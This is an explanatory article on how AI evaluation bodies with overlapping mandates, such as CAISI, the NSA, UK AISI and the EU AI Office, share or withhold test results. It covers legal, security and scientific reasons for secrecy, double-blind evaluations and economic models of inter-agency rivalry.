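# Information sharing among AI evaluation bodies with overlapping mandates

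## Who evaluates AI models, and where their mandates overlap

Information sharing among AI evaluation bodies is the exchange of test results, methods, warnings and model access between the organisations that check advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Since 2023 governments have founded institutes for this work, a US security agency has taken on part of it, and the European Union has given it to a regulator. Private organisations and the companies that build the models also do it. Many of these bodies test the same models for the same dangers, so one may hold a finding that another needs. It is unclear whether they keep such findings from one another because they compete, and whether merging them would make them share more. Three easily confused claims each need their own evidence: that a body did not share something, that it kept silent out of rivalry, and that a merger would have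 changed its behaviour.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. For instance, to learn whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers might give it practice networks to break into and count how often it succeeds.

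The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first guidance document from the international network of national institutes. The guidance sets out the usual steps in an evaluation. Evaluators decide what they want to learn and choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They fix the settings in which the model runs so that others can compare the results with their own. They then work on prompts and tools until the model performs as well as it can. This step is called elicitation, and it matters because a low score may only reflect poor elicitation. Throughout, they keep logs and check the test itself for faults.

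Logs matter more now that models act as agents, carrying out many steps without a human prompt. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A check of the final booking may find nothing wrong, while the full log would show a huge mistake along the way. An evaluator that shares only a score therefore leaves out much of what it knows.

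Most evaluations begin with the developer, the company that builds the model. It tests the model itself and may also let outsiders test it before release, which is called pre-deployment access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said in a May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them.

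The developer is also usually the one who acts on the result, by fixing a weakness or delaying a release. Governments sometimes act too, though not always on their own testers' advice. When the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, its own testing centre seems to have run its tests only days before. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that those tests had little influence on the decision.

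### The bodies and their powers

An evaluation body, or evaluator, is an organisation that tests AI models for capabilities, risks or weak safeguards and reports to decision-makers. Its mandate is the set of tasks given to it by law, order, contract or its own charter.

| Body | Founded | Power over developers | Source of model access | Main risks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, US Commerce Department | First leaders in February 2024, as the US AI Safety Institute | None | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open models | Cyber, biological, chemical; flaws in foreign models |
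| US National Security Agency (NSA) | 1952; testing role since June 2026 | Director decides which models count as "covered"; cannot license or block | Voluntary offers from developers, up to 30 days ahead of other trusted partners | Advanced hacking ability, in classified tests |
| US Energy Department's national laboratories | From 1943 | None | Joint work with other agencies | Nuclear and other weapons risks |
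| UK AISI | April 2023, as a taskforce | None | Voluntary agreements | National security and public safety, including cyber; strength of safeguards |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Can demand information and access, order corrective measures, and fine | Law, since August 2026 | Systemic risks, including cyberattack and loss of control |
| Other network members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | Mostly 2024 or later | None as evaluators | Joint tests, open models, voluntary agreements | Varies by country |
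| Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Mostly since 2022 | None | Agreement with the developer | Loss of control, deception, cyber |
| Developers' own teams | Varies by company | Whatever the company's management grants | Direct, from training onward | Risks in the company's own safety policy |

The Biden administration founded CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI is still the more familiar name. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre has no permanent head, so the director of NIST, its parent agency, is filling in.

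Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a federal loan. The Associated Press gives only the centre's annual allocation of 10 million dollars. Transformer gives about 15 million for 2026 because it adds half of a 10-million-dollar loan, which the centre receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computing projects. The Associated Press therefore puts the budget of CAISI's British counterpart at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both ratios imply a British budget of between 80 and 90 million dollars.

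CAISI's UK counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research spending plans, DSIT (2025) set aside £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, and Transformer put its total staff at more than three times CAISI's. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but one model can go through several evaluations, so the two totals do not show which body has done more.

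The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and defends US government networks, became involved in model testing through a June 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It is unclear how far this work has progressed. In August, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that he did not disclose whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could also mean ordinary use of a model through a company's service, rather than testing.

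NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the Energy Department among the agencies with which CAISI is to develop and conduct evaluations. Some of the department's laboratories design US nuclear weapons, so their staff can check a model's answers against secrets that a civilian tester may not see.

Only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. These include fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office may evaluate a model only when the documents it has demanded prove insufficient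 or when its panel of scientific experts raises an alert about a systemic risk. The European Commission says the office has more than 125 staff. Of these, 71 work in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts there in 2027.

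Developers can limit the access they give private evaluators, or do without them. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that leading US developers have promised the White House that they will set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. These commitments may increase demand for private evaluators' work.

### Three kinds of overlap

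Two evaluators' mandates can overlap in the model they test, the risk they test for, or the decision-maker they advise.

CAISI and UK AISI both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it. CAISI assessed the model, and UK AISI measured its hacking skills alongside those of other open models. Neither institute needed Z.ai's permission, and the overlap did not disadvantage either of them.

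Both CAISI and the NSA test AI models for hacking ability. Formally, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, and the June order assigned the classified cyber tests to the NSA and two other departments. The division is less clear in practice because CAISI's agreements with developers also provide for testing in classified settings.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director at the White House, is a decision-maker whose role spans both the NSA and CAISI. Under the June order, the NSA's director must consult him before deciding which models count as "covered". Cairncross also has a role in CAISI. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited him and the White House science chief, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the centre.

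Bodies with overlapping mandates are rivals only when one gains credit, budget, jurisdiction or access at another's expense, which requires something scarce and someone who divides it. Credit here means the recognition for a finding that brings a body money, influence or further access. UK AISI gets its budget from the UK government under a plan that runs to 2030, and a CAISI report on GLM-5.2 does not reduce it. CAISI and the NSA, by contrast, cover the same risk for the same administration, and the White House can move a task from one to the other.

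*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes officials who were upset at Cairncross's growing influence. They thought the executive order had told a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. The anonymous sources describe a dispute over jurisdiction, which does not show that either agency kept findings from the other. However, in a letter published by his office as *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd urged the White House to let the two work together.

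Developers can also lead evaluation bodies to compete, even across borders, because they limit access to unreleased models. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, that they had chosen to work with UK AISI because it did the best work (*The global AI safety institute network, explained*). The evidence is anecdotal and dates from 2024, but it suggests that a good reputation gets an institute access to its next model. That reputation rests partly on system cards, the public reports on a model's tests and risks that developers release with each major model. Transformer noted that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The cards don't show whether CAISI found nothing or reported its findings privately.

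### What evaluators can share

Evaluators have several different things to give one another, and they differ in who controls them and in what disclosure can damage.

- Model access starts with the developer, but a body that has it can bring others in. Evaluators from across the US government may join CAISI's tests, and Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA's British counterparts had Mythos through UK AISI. Access can also be partial. For the international network's joint tests, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records separately which institutes designed a test and which ran the models themselves.
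- Results range from a single score to the complete logs. In Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the institute asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand and trust a result. Developers promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for a pledge to tell governments about test designs, results and planned fixes, because the wording was full of "may" and "aim to".
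- Test methods and test questions call for different handling. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and loses nothing by it. A held-out test, whose questions evaluators keep secret so that nobody can train a model on them, loses its value once the questions leak.
- Incident reports cover things that went wrong, or nearly did, in testing or in use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, also counts attack patterns and lessons from incident response, and describes organisations as learning these in isolation and sharing them inconsistently, if at all.
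- Threat intelligence is knowledge of who is trying to steal, sabotage or misuse models, and how. Intelligence agencies hold much of it and may have to protect the source along with the content.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Lara Thurnherr (2025) sorted information into categories that the two institutes should share, withhold or judge case by case. Thurnherr stressed that the factors behind these decisions change and need continuous monitoring.

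### Three reasons for withholding

Withholding means not passing on information that another evaluator could use, whatever the reason. The reasons fall into three groups.

Laws, contracts and security classifications can bar an evaluation body from sharing information. Under the June order, for example, developers offer models to the US government subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure terms. The government could lose its access if an official broke those terms to help a colleague in another agency.

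A body should not share information when disclosure would cause harm or spoil a test, even if no rule forbids it. The Canadian institute calls for "selective disclosure" for these reasons. Under this approach, evaluators explain their purpose and method but withhold hazardous chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber test data and working techniques for bypassing safeguards.

An evaluation body may also be unwilling to share information that it could share lawfully and safely, because it expects to lose by doing so. Rivalry is one reason, but even a body with no competitors may hold back because its staff are short of time, ashamed of a botched test, or afraid of annoying the developer that supplies their models.

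The remedies also differ. Putting two agencies under one head might stop them from competing, but it would not release either from a nondisclosure agreement or make a dangerous dataset safe to share.

Outsiders cannot tell from silence alone whether a body is withholding information for legal reasons, for security or scientific reasons, or out of reluctance. To check a legal reason, they can read the rule and find out whether the body asked for permission or a waiver. A body with a security or scientific reason should withhold only the hazardous part, and should be willing to brief a recipient with the right clearance and secure systems. Signs of reluctance include giving outsiders what the body denies to a competitor, or delaying until its own report is out or its budget is settled. Internal messages and testimony would be better evidence still. Even a genuine rule deserves scrutiny, because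 a body can lobby for a restriction that happens to silence its competitor.

In June 2026, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the executive order into effect. Those who had pushed for the order cited national security, while some officials took the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation. In November, the Associated Press still described the centre as no longer publishing its research. But NIST's website carries a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released a week after the Journal's report, so the halt cannot have covered everything.

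The halt also concerned sharing with the public. The Journal's sources said that CAISI kept evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies, which fits a security motive better than a wish to keep information from a competitor. If CAISI's reports had stopped reaching cleared colleagues at the NSA, or NSA results had stopped reaching CAISI, the evidence of rivalry would be much stronger. A list of who inside the government has received each agency's reports since June would be better evidence than anyone's account of the motives.

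## Legal, security and scientific reasons not to share

Even an evaluator with no competitors would keep some of its work private, because some of the information it holds belongs to a developer or a security agency, and some would do damage if it spread. These obstacles differ in who can remove them. Few prevent all sharing, since an evaluator can often give a summary or a yes-or-no answer when it can't share the full finding.

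### Developers' confidentiality terms

Developers that let outsiders test an unreleased model reveal commercial secrets, such as what the model can do and how soon it might come out, so they want a say in who else learns them. It is hard to know how much say they have, because NIST's release about CAISI's May 2026 agreements, reprinted in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, quotes no confidentiality terms. The release says that the agreements "support information-sharing" and that evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies. Colleagues inside the US government can evidently learn a good deal, but whether a foreign institute or a private evaluator may learn any of it depends on wording that the release leaves out. Models offered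 under the June 2026 executive order come with their own nondisclosure terms.

Unless a law overrides the confidentiality contract, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to share its findings. The developer may agree readily once the model is on sale. Before then, even a yes-or-no finding can be commercially valuable, because it would show competitors how advanced the new model is. The evaluator can still share what it made itself, such as its testing software or a general lesson about elicitation, provided that neither reveals confidential details about the model.

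Test questions can come with similar terms. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Data providers wrote the questions under strict nondisclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share them broadly even with the working groups that had defined the hazards. An evaluator that wants to show a colleague one full exchange with a model might therefore need the data provider's consent to share the question and the developer's consent to share the answer.

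In the European Union, confidentiality is also a matter of statute. Article 78 of the AI Act protects confidential information, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* page carries the passage that explains why. Everyone involved in applying the Act should respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in their work, in accordance with EU or national law. The recital names the interests at stake:

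- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets
- the effective implementation of the Act
- public and national security
- the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings
- the integrity of classified information.

The stated purpose of confidentiality is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between national and EU authorities. It is meant to help regulators exchange information, since an authority will share more with another that can keep the information secret. The listed interests can still conflict. The same investigation may require secrecy at one point and an exchange of files with another authority soon after. Margoni and King (2026) note that two parties to the same transaction may both invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, one to demand transparency and the other to defend secrecy.

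### Classification and originator control

Governments classify information whose release could damage national security. People can see it only if they have the right level of clearance and, usually, need it for their work. An evaluator who learns that a model can correct a mistake in a weapon design may be unable to tell most colleagues, let alone a foreign institute. Generally, only the agency that classified the information, or an authority above it, can lower its classification level.

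Some model testing is already classified. The US Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that nobody had used an advanced model in a top-secret environment before. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI will also test those three companies' models in the classified settings its agreements allow.

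The nuclear work is an example of what an agency can share despite classification. According to Anthropic, after a year of tests the NNSA listed signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups.

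The partners then had to check the classifier without sharing their most realistic material, because the NNSA could not release its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the labels were right. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear-weapons prompts and raised no false alarms.

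Those are the company's own figures, and the artificial prompts were probably easier to sort than real ones. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Still, the NNSA turned secret knowledge into a usable product without declassifying that knowledge. To do this, someone with clearance had to spend time writing a version that others could read.

Under originator control, a rule common among intelligence agencies, the recipient of a report must get permission from the agency that wrote it before passing it to anyone else. US agencies mark such reports ORCON, for "originator controlled". If the NSA gave CAISI a finding on these terms, CAISI could not forward it to UK AISI, even to a British official with the right clearance. Only the NSA could approve that or supply a summary for wider release. A joint report built from several agencies' material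 would need consent from each of them.

The restriction covers the report and what the recipient learned from it. It doesn't stop UK AISI from finding the same weakness in its own tests. A body can sometimes discover information that another isn't allowed to share with it if both have access to the same model.

### Dangerous methods

Attackers can use the same elicitation techniques as testers. A set of prompts that brings out everything a model knows about breaking into power stations is a good test, but it would also help someone planning a break-in. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Lara Thurnherr adds that test results can do harm even without the techniques, because they may point a malicious group towards a line of research it would otherwise have dismissed.

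The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If an institute sends a technique to the nine other members of the international network, and each has a hypothetical 5 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. An institute that accepts the risk of sharing with one trusted partner may therefore find the risk of sharing with the whole network unacceptable.

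No agency or company can remove this barrier by giving permission. The hazard shrinks once the developer fixes the weakness, although the same technique may still work against other models. Until then, an evaluator can usually disclose the area of risk, roughly how serious it is and whether a fix is on the way, while sharing the technique itself only with recipients who have secure systems and a use for it.

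It is often unclear what counts as dangerous. Thurnherr points out that safety research is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable, because making AI systems safer also makes them more reliable. A nervous institute could call almost anything it produces dangerous.

### Held-out tests

Test questions often leak into training data, and a model that has seen them may score well from memory. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they examined. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who found in 2026 that contamination inflates scores more when more material has leaked and when the model is larger.

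Using a test puts it at risk, because the questions an evaluator sends to a model through the developer's online service arrive on the developer's computers as plain text. Developers may sign contracts and promise "zero logging", meaning they keep no record of the questions. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind that such measures have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. But in the technical report they co-wrote with Trask, all three warn that questions could still slip into training by accident.

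An evaluator may refuse to share its questions even with a colleague it trusts completely. The colleague would want to test other companies' models with them, and the questions could then leak from any of those companies.

The owner of a test can choose to share the questions at any time, unless a data provider's terms prevent it, but it cannot undo that decision. It can share most of what a colleague needs without revealing the questions: the subject of the test, the scoring rule, the results and perhaps a few retired examples. It could also run the test on the colleague's behalf. However, the colleague cannot check the questions for mistakes, so it has to take some of the result on trust.

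Institutes can avoid the problem altogether by using public tests. UK AISI describes a joint exercise on AI agents in which the participants drew their tasks from public benchmarks. Because they were interested mainly in how to run such tests and less in the models' scores, it mattered little if a model had seen the tasks before. Prior exposure would matter much more if a government wanted to know whether a new model was dangerous.

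### Thurnherr's framework

Thurnherr wrote her 2025 paper for the UK and US institutes, which had more direct access to the leading developers than the rest of the international network. The first step in her framework is to decide whether sharing a piece of information would do any good. Sharing might build trust, help other institutes work faster, or bring their standards closer together. Closer standards would spare developers conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the laxest rules.

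If sharing would help, the institute asks whether the information includes potentially sensitive proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance research into more capable AI or increase risks to national security. It answers each question with yes, no or unclear, and uses the answers to sort information into three tiers.

| Tier | Answers | What the institute should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
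| "No Brainers" | No to both | Share with the network by default | Lessons from running an institute; evaluation and risk-management standards; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area" | At least one unclear, none yes | Decide case by case, according to domestic priorities | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results from tests after release; results from pre-release tests, once the model is out |
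| "High Trust" | At least one yes | Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Results from pre-release tests, before the model is out; access to unreleased models; model weights and other proprietary details; reports of cyber incidents at developers |

The same test result can thus change tier on the day of release. Before release, it might reach the developer's competitors or another country's government while they could still benefit from it. That risk is smaller afterwards, though a very detailed result could still annoy the developer.

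In a hypothetical example, UK AISI discovers two weeks before a model's release that the model can take control of a common type of factory equipment. The model succeeds in 12 of 40 held-out exercises, but only when testers split the task into small steps in a particular way. Meanwhile, Singapore's institute is preparing to test a competing model.

The score of 12 out of 40 describes an unreleased product, so it belongs in the "High Trust" tier. UK AISI should not send it to the network, but might tell CAISI. On release day the score moves to the "Gray Area", and UK AISI has to decide how much detail to give. The exact way of splitting the task contains nothing proprietary, but it could help someone attack a factory, so UK AISI should hold it back even after the release. UK AISI can send Singapore the general advice to try splitting tasks into steps straight away. Singapore needs this more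 than the other details, because its testers might otherwise give the competing model a falsely reassuring score.

The example also shows two gaps in the framework. Neither of Thurnherr's questions is about spoiled tests, so UK AISI's only direct reason under the framework to protect its 40 exercises is that they might help an attacker. And a yes to either question keeps a finding from the network, however alarming the finding is. The framework is strictest just before release, when a warning would give other countries the most time to prepare. The only way round this is to share with one ally, which leaves out most of the network.

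Thurnherr calls the framework provisional. Its categories are broad, and she expects that narrower ones would settle many unclear cases. She also leaves some drawbacks of sharing for later research, including the staff time it takes and the loss of independent judgement when every institute follows the same approach.

Thurnherr's main caveat is that the conditions of 2025 may not last. Institutes without legal powers depend on developers' goodwill. If they share a company's information too widely, the company may tell them less next time. These institutes have reason to be more cautious than their contracts require, whether or not they have rivals. She expects goodwill to matter less if institutes gain the power to compel disclosure. The EU AI Office has had such a power since August 2026, so fear of losing access should matter less there than at CAISI or UK AISI.

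### Tests that hide the model and the questions

Some of these conflicts have a partial technical solution. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data that its owners keep private. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential for reasons of intellectual property, data protection or national security. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards and best practices.

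OpenMined's software, PySyft, can run what its developers call a double-blind evaluation. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The developer or the evaluator rents a secure enclave, a group of chips that encrypt everything they hold in memory. The cloud company that owns the chips cannot read the contents.
2. The enclave produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check this, so that neither has to fear a hidden program that copies their data.
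3. The developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions. Each can black out parts of its own code. The software then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed in advance.

Anthropic and UK AISI tried an early version of double-blind evaluation in 2024, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that they used only public material. The model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the test was five rows from a biology dataset. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trials in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Singapore's institute and AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, each tested Gemini 2.5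 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. CAISI was not among the partners.

Trask and colleagues report that the 2026 trials fell short of the design. Rewriting Google's code so that the software could check all of it proved too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without a full inspection. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. This is a serious weakness because the method's secrecy depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together against the user. Here the cloud company also owned the model and had an interest in the score. An evaluator that distrusted Google would have gained less from the arrangement than "double-blind" suggests.

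There are practical limits too. Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics chip, but the largest models would need many machines working together. Encryption slows the computation by less than 5 per cent, and most of the delay comes from legal agreements and from people reviewing each other's code.

The method solves only part of the problem of sharing between evaluators. It could let one institute run its held-out test on a model that only another institute can access, without handing over the questions, although the trials did not attempt this. The owner of the result can still choose whether to share it. Some findings would still be dangerous to share, and classified ones could still be read only by people with clearance.

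### Good reasons as pretexts

A body that does not want to help a competitor can use any of these reasons as an excuse without lying. It can leave a real obstacle in place by choosing not to ask the developer for consent or not to write an unclassified summary.

Article 78 of the AI Act protects legitimate trade secrets, but companies can obstruct the Act's transparency rules by claiming that a system's basic functions are proprietary (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Evaluators can likewise exaggerate their reasons for not sharing, and outsiders will struggle to detect this because the evidence is in a contract, a secret file or a set of test questions that they are not allowed to see.

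A body's reason for not sharing is suspect if it does not fit what the body is withholding. The need to protect a held-out test justifies keeping the questions secret, but it is a poor reason to hide the score. A reason is also suspect if it no longer applies. If a body cites a coming release and is still withholding information months after the model went on sale, it should give its colleagues a new explanation. It is more suspicious still if new explanations keep appearing, for example if the developer consents to sharing and the body then cites a security problem it had never mentioned.

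An evaluator that withholds a test only to protect its questions should still be willing to run the test for another evaluator and report the result. If it refuses to do that too, it probably has other reasons for not sharing.

None of these signs proves rivalry. The best check is to compare how a body treats two recipients with the same clearance and the same need, only one of which competes with it. If both wait equally long, the delay is more likely due to caution or a staff shortage. An inspector with access to the files could make that comparison.

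## How rivalry makes an evaluator withhold

Officials who divide budgets and tasks compare evaluation bodies, and are less impressed by a finding they have already heard from someone else. A body can therefore lose funding or tasks by helping a competitor, even when the help makes the public safer.

Suppose that two bodies in the same government test models for hacking ability and advise the same official. Rivalry could lead to silence in five steps:

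1. The first body discovers that a new model can break into a common type of server.
2. Its director expects the official to remember who gave the warning when setting next year's budgets.
3. If the first body passes the finding on at once, the second can repeat the test, add to it and deliver a better report.
4. The official then credits the second body, or both equally, and the first has less to show for its work.
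5. The director foresees this and keeps the finding, or holds it back until the first body's own report is out.

The chain can break if the official doesn't notice who found what, or has no money to move from one body to the other. UK AISI's funding plan runs to 2030, so the funding step is weaker there than at a body that has to ask for money every year.

*Share and Share Alike* (Sales, 2010) describes a similar chain among US intelligence agencies. Sales, a law professor who had worked on information sharing at two US departments, argues that agencies want influence over the senior officials who read their reports. If the FBI gives the CIA a lead and the CIA turns it into a breakthrough, the President may credit the CIA. The President's daily intelligence brief also has limited space, so agencies try to fill it with their own work and crowd out other agencies' work. Sales calls this evidence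 anecdotal and his conclusions tentative because much of what agencies do with their information is presumably still classified.

In this account, influence is close to zero-sum, because a President who listens more to one agency listens less to another. An agency would therefore swap information only if it expected to gain more than its rival, whereas a company would accept any swap that left it better off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a swap would improve the CIA's reports by 4 and the FBI's by 5. The CIA would refuse, although both would do better work.

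Neither agency knows these values in advance, because it has not seen the other's files. Sales thinks cautious agencies refuse to share because they fear the rival will gain more. AI evaluators that have tested the same model are somewhat better placed, since each can guess roughly what the other has found.

### When sharing pays

In an example with invented numbers, a body finds a weakness in a model. If it keeps the finding from its rival and takes it to the official, it earns credit worth 8. Sharing the finding with the rival would reduce that credit by 3, and writing it up would take effort worth 0.5. But the rival could then look for the same weakness in other models, and the body values that extra safety at 2. Sharing is therefore worth 8 − 3 − 0.5 + 2 = 6.5, which is less than 8, so the body withholds the finding.

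The 8 appears on both sides and drops out of the comparison. In general, a body shares only if

safety gain, as the finder values it > lost credit + effort.

| Case | Safety gain | Lost credit | Effort | Keeping yields | Sharing yields | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 6.5 | Withhold |
| Graver danger | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 9.5 | Share |
| Rival names the finder in its report | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 | Share |
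| Sharing takes no effort | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 7 | Withhold |
| No rival, but a long approval process | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 8 | 7.5 | Withhold |

Better file-sharing software would not change this body's decision, because the credit lost by sharing is enough alone to outweigh the safety gain. In the last case, the body has no rival but still withholds information, and a shorter approval process would fix that.

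The credit that the finder loses may pass to the rival. If it does, the government as a whole gives up only 0.5 in effort and gains at least 2 in safety. Sales similarly argues that an intelligence agency that hoards information gets all the benefit, while other agencies and the officials they advise bear the harm.

The safety gain affects the finder's decision only as much as the finder cares about it. Evaluators often join these bodies because they worry about the dangers of AI, and professional duty could raise the value they put on a colleague's work. In the original example, duty would have to add more than 1.5 to reverse the decision. This is likely when the danger is grave or little credit is at stake, and less likely when a director thinks the body's survival depends on the next report. The 9/11 Commission concluded that good people can overcome bad structures but should not have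 to. Professional norms can also discourage sharing, since a careful scientist may want to check a result before circulating it.

A body can also share later. Suppose it waits two months, until its own report is out. The lost credit falls from 3 to 0.5, because everyone now knows who made the discovery. The safety gain also falls, from 2 to 1.2, because the rival gets the warning late. Sharing then yields 8 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 8.2, which is better for the body than sharing at once or never sharing. So this kind of rivalry is more likely to cause delay than permanent silence.

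Delay can still do a lot of damage in AI testing. A two-month delay would be longer than the head start of up to 30 days that developers may give the US government under the June 2026 executive order.

### Credit, jurisdiction and model access

What a body keeps quiet about, and for how long, depends on what it is competing for.

An evaluation body that competes for credit risks losing it to a rival mainly before it publishes a finding. After publication, it has little reason to hide the finding and may even want its rival to cite it.

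Staff who move between bodies weaken this motive. A tester who expects to join the rival next year loses less if the rival's report succeeds, and keeps their personal reputation when they move. In the original example, the lost credit must fall from 3 to below 1.5 before the body shares, so the people who decide would have to expect to recover more than half of it. Researchers who publish under their own names could plausibly expect that, but the director, who usually decides what to share, is less likely to because the director's budget stays with the old body. People who change jobs also take what they know with them, but nondisclosure terms and secrecy laws still bind them.

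A body that competes for jurisdiction fears losing the task itself. Sales imagines that the FBI discovers a Russian spy at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The FBI would want to prosecute, while the CIA would want to turn the spy into a double agent and feed false information to Moscow. If the FBI told the CIA about the case, the CIA would demand a say in it and might take it over. So the FBI has a reason to hide the investigation's existence as well as its findings. Publishing first protects a body's credit, but it would not help the FBI keep the case.

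Sales also recounts that in October 1942, officers of the CIA's wartime predecessor broke into the Spanish embassy in Washington to copy a cipher tape. The FBI, a rival agency, learned of the operation, and its director, J. Edgar Hoover, sent agents to arrest the officers. The agents arrived with their siren on, which ended the operation and could have exposed it.

An AI evaluator might have a similar worry. If CAISI told the NSA early that a model was unusually good at hacking, the NSA could argue that the work belonged in classified testing, where the June order gave the NSA a leading role. This is only a possible motive for withholding the finding.

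However, agencies don't always want more jurisdiction. For years the FBI resisted taking on drug investigations because it feared that the drug problem was unsolvable and would damage its reputation. An evaluator might likewise be glad to hand over a risk it can't test well, along with everything it knows about the risk.

When evaluation bodies compete for access to a model, the developer decides who gets it. A body that shares its findings helps its rival do better work on the next model, and the developer may then prefer the rival. A developer can give the same model to several bodies, so access is scarce only if the developer limits the number of testers or has too few engineers to answer all their questions.

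Fear of annoying the developer can look like rivalry here, but it would make a body equally discreet with everyone.

### A formal model of turf wars

Economists and political scientists have studied a similar choice outside AI. *Turf Wars* (Herrera, Reuben and Ting, 2016) begins with examples that include the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which divided its money for undercover drug purchases among its regions according to their arrests. A single heroin network might concern six regions, but a region that passed on a lead risked losing the credit for the arrest and the money that followed. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, who described the scheme in 1978, warned that staff would keep leads and informants to themselves. The agency responded with joint task forces, but regional offices were reluctant to lend their best agents, and it was still hard to tell who deserved the credit.

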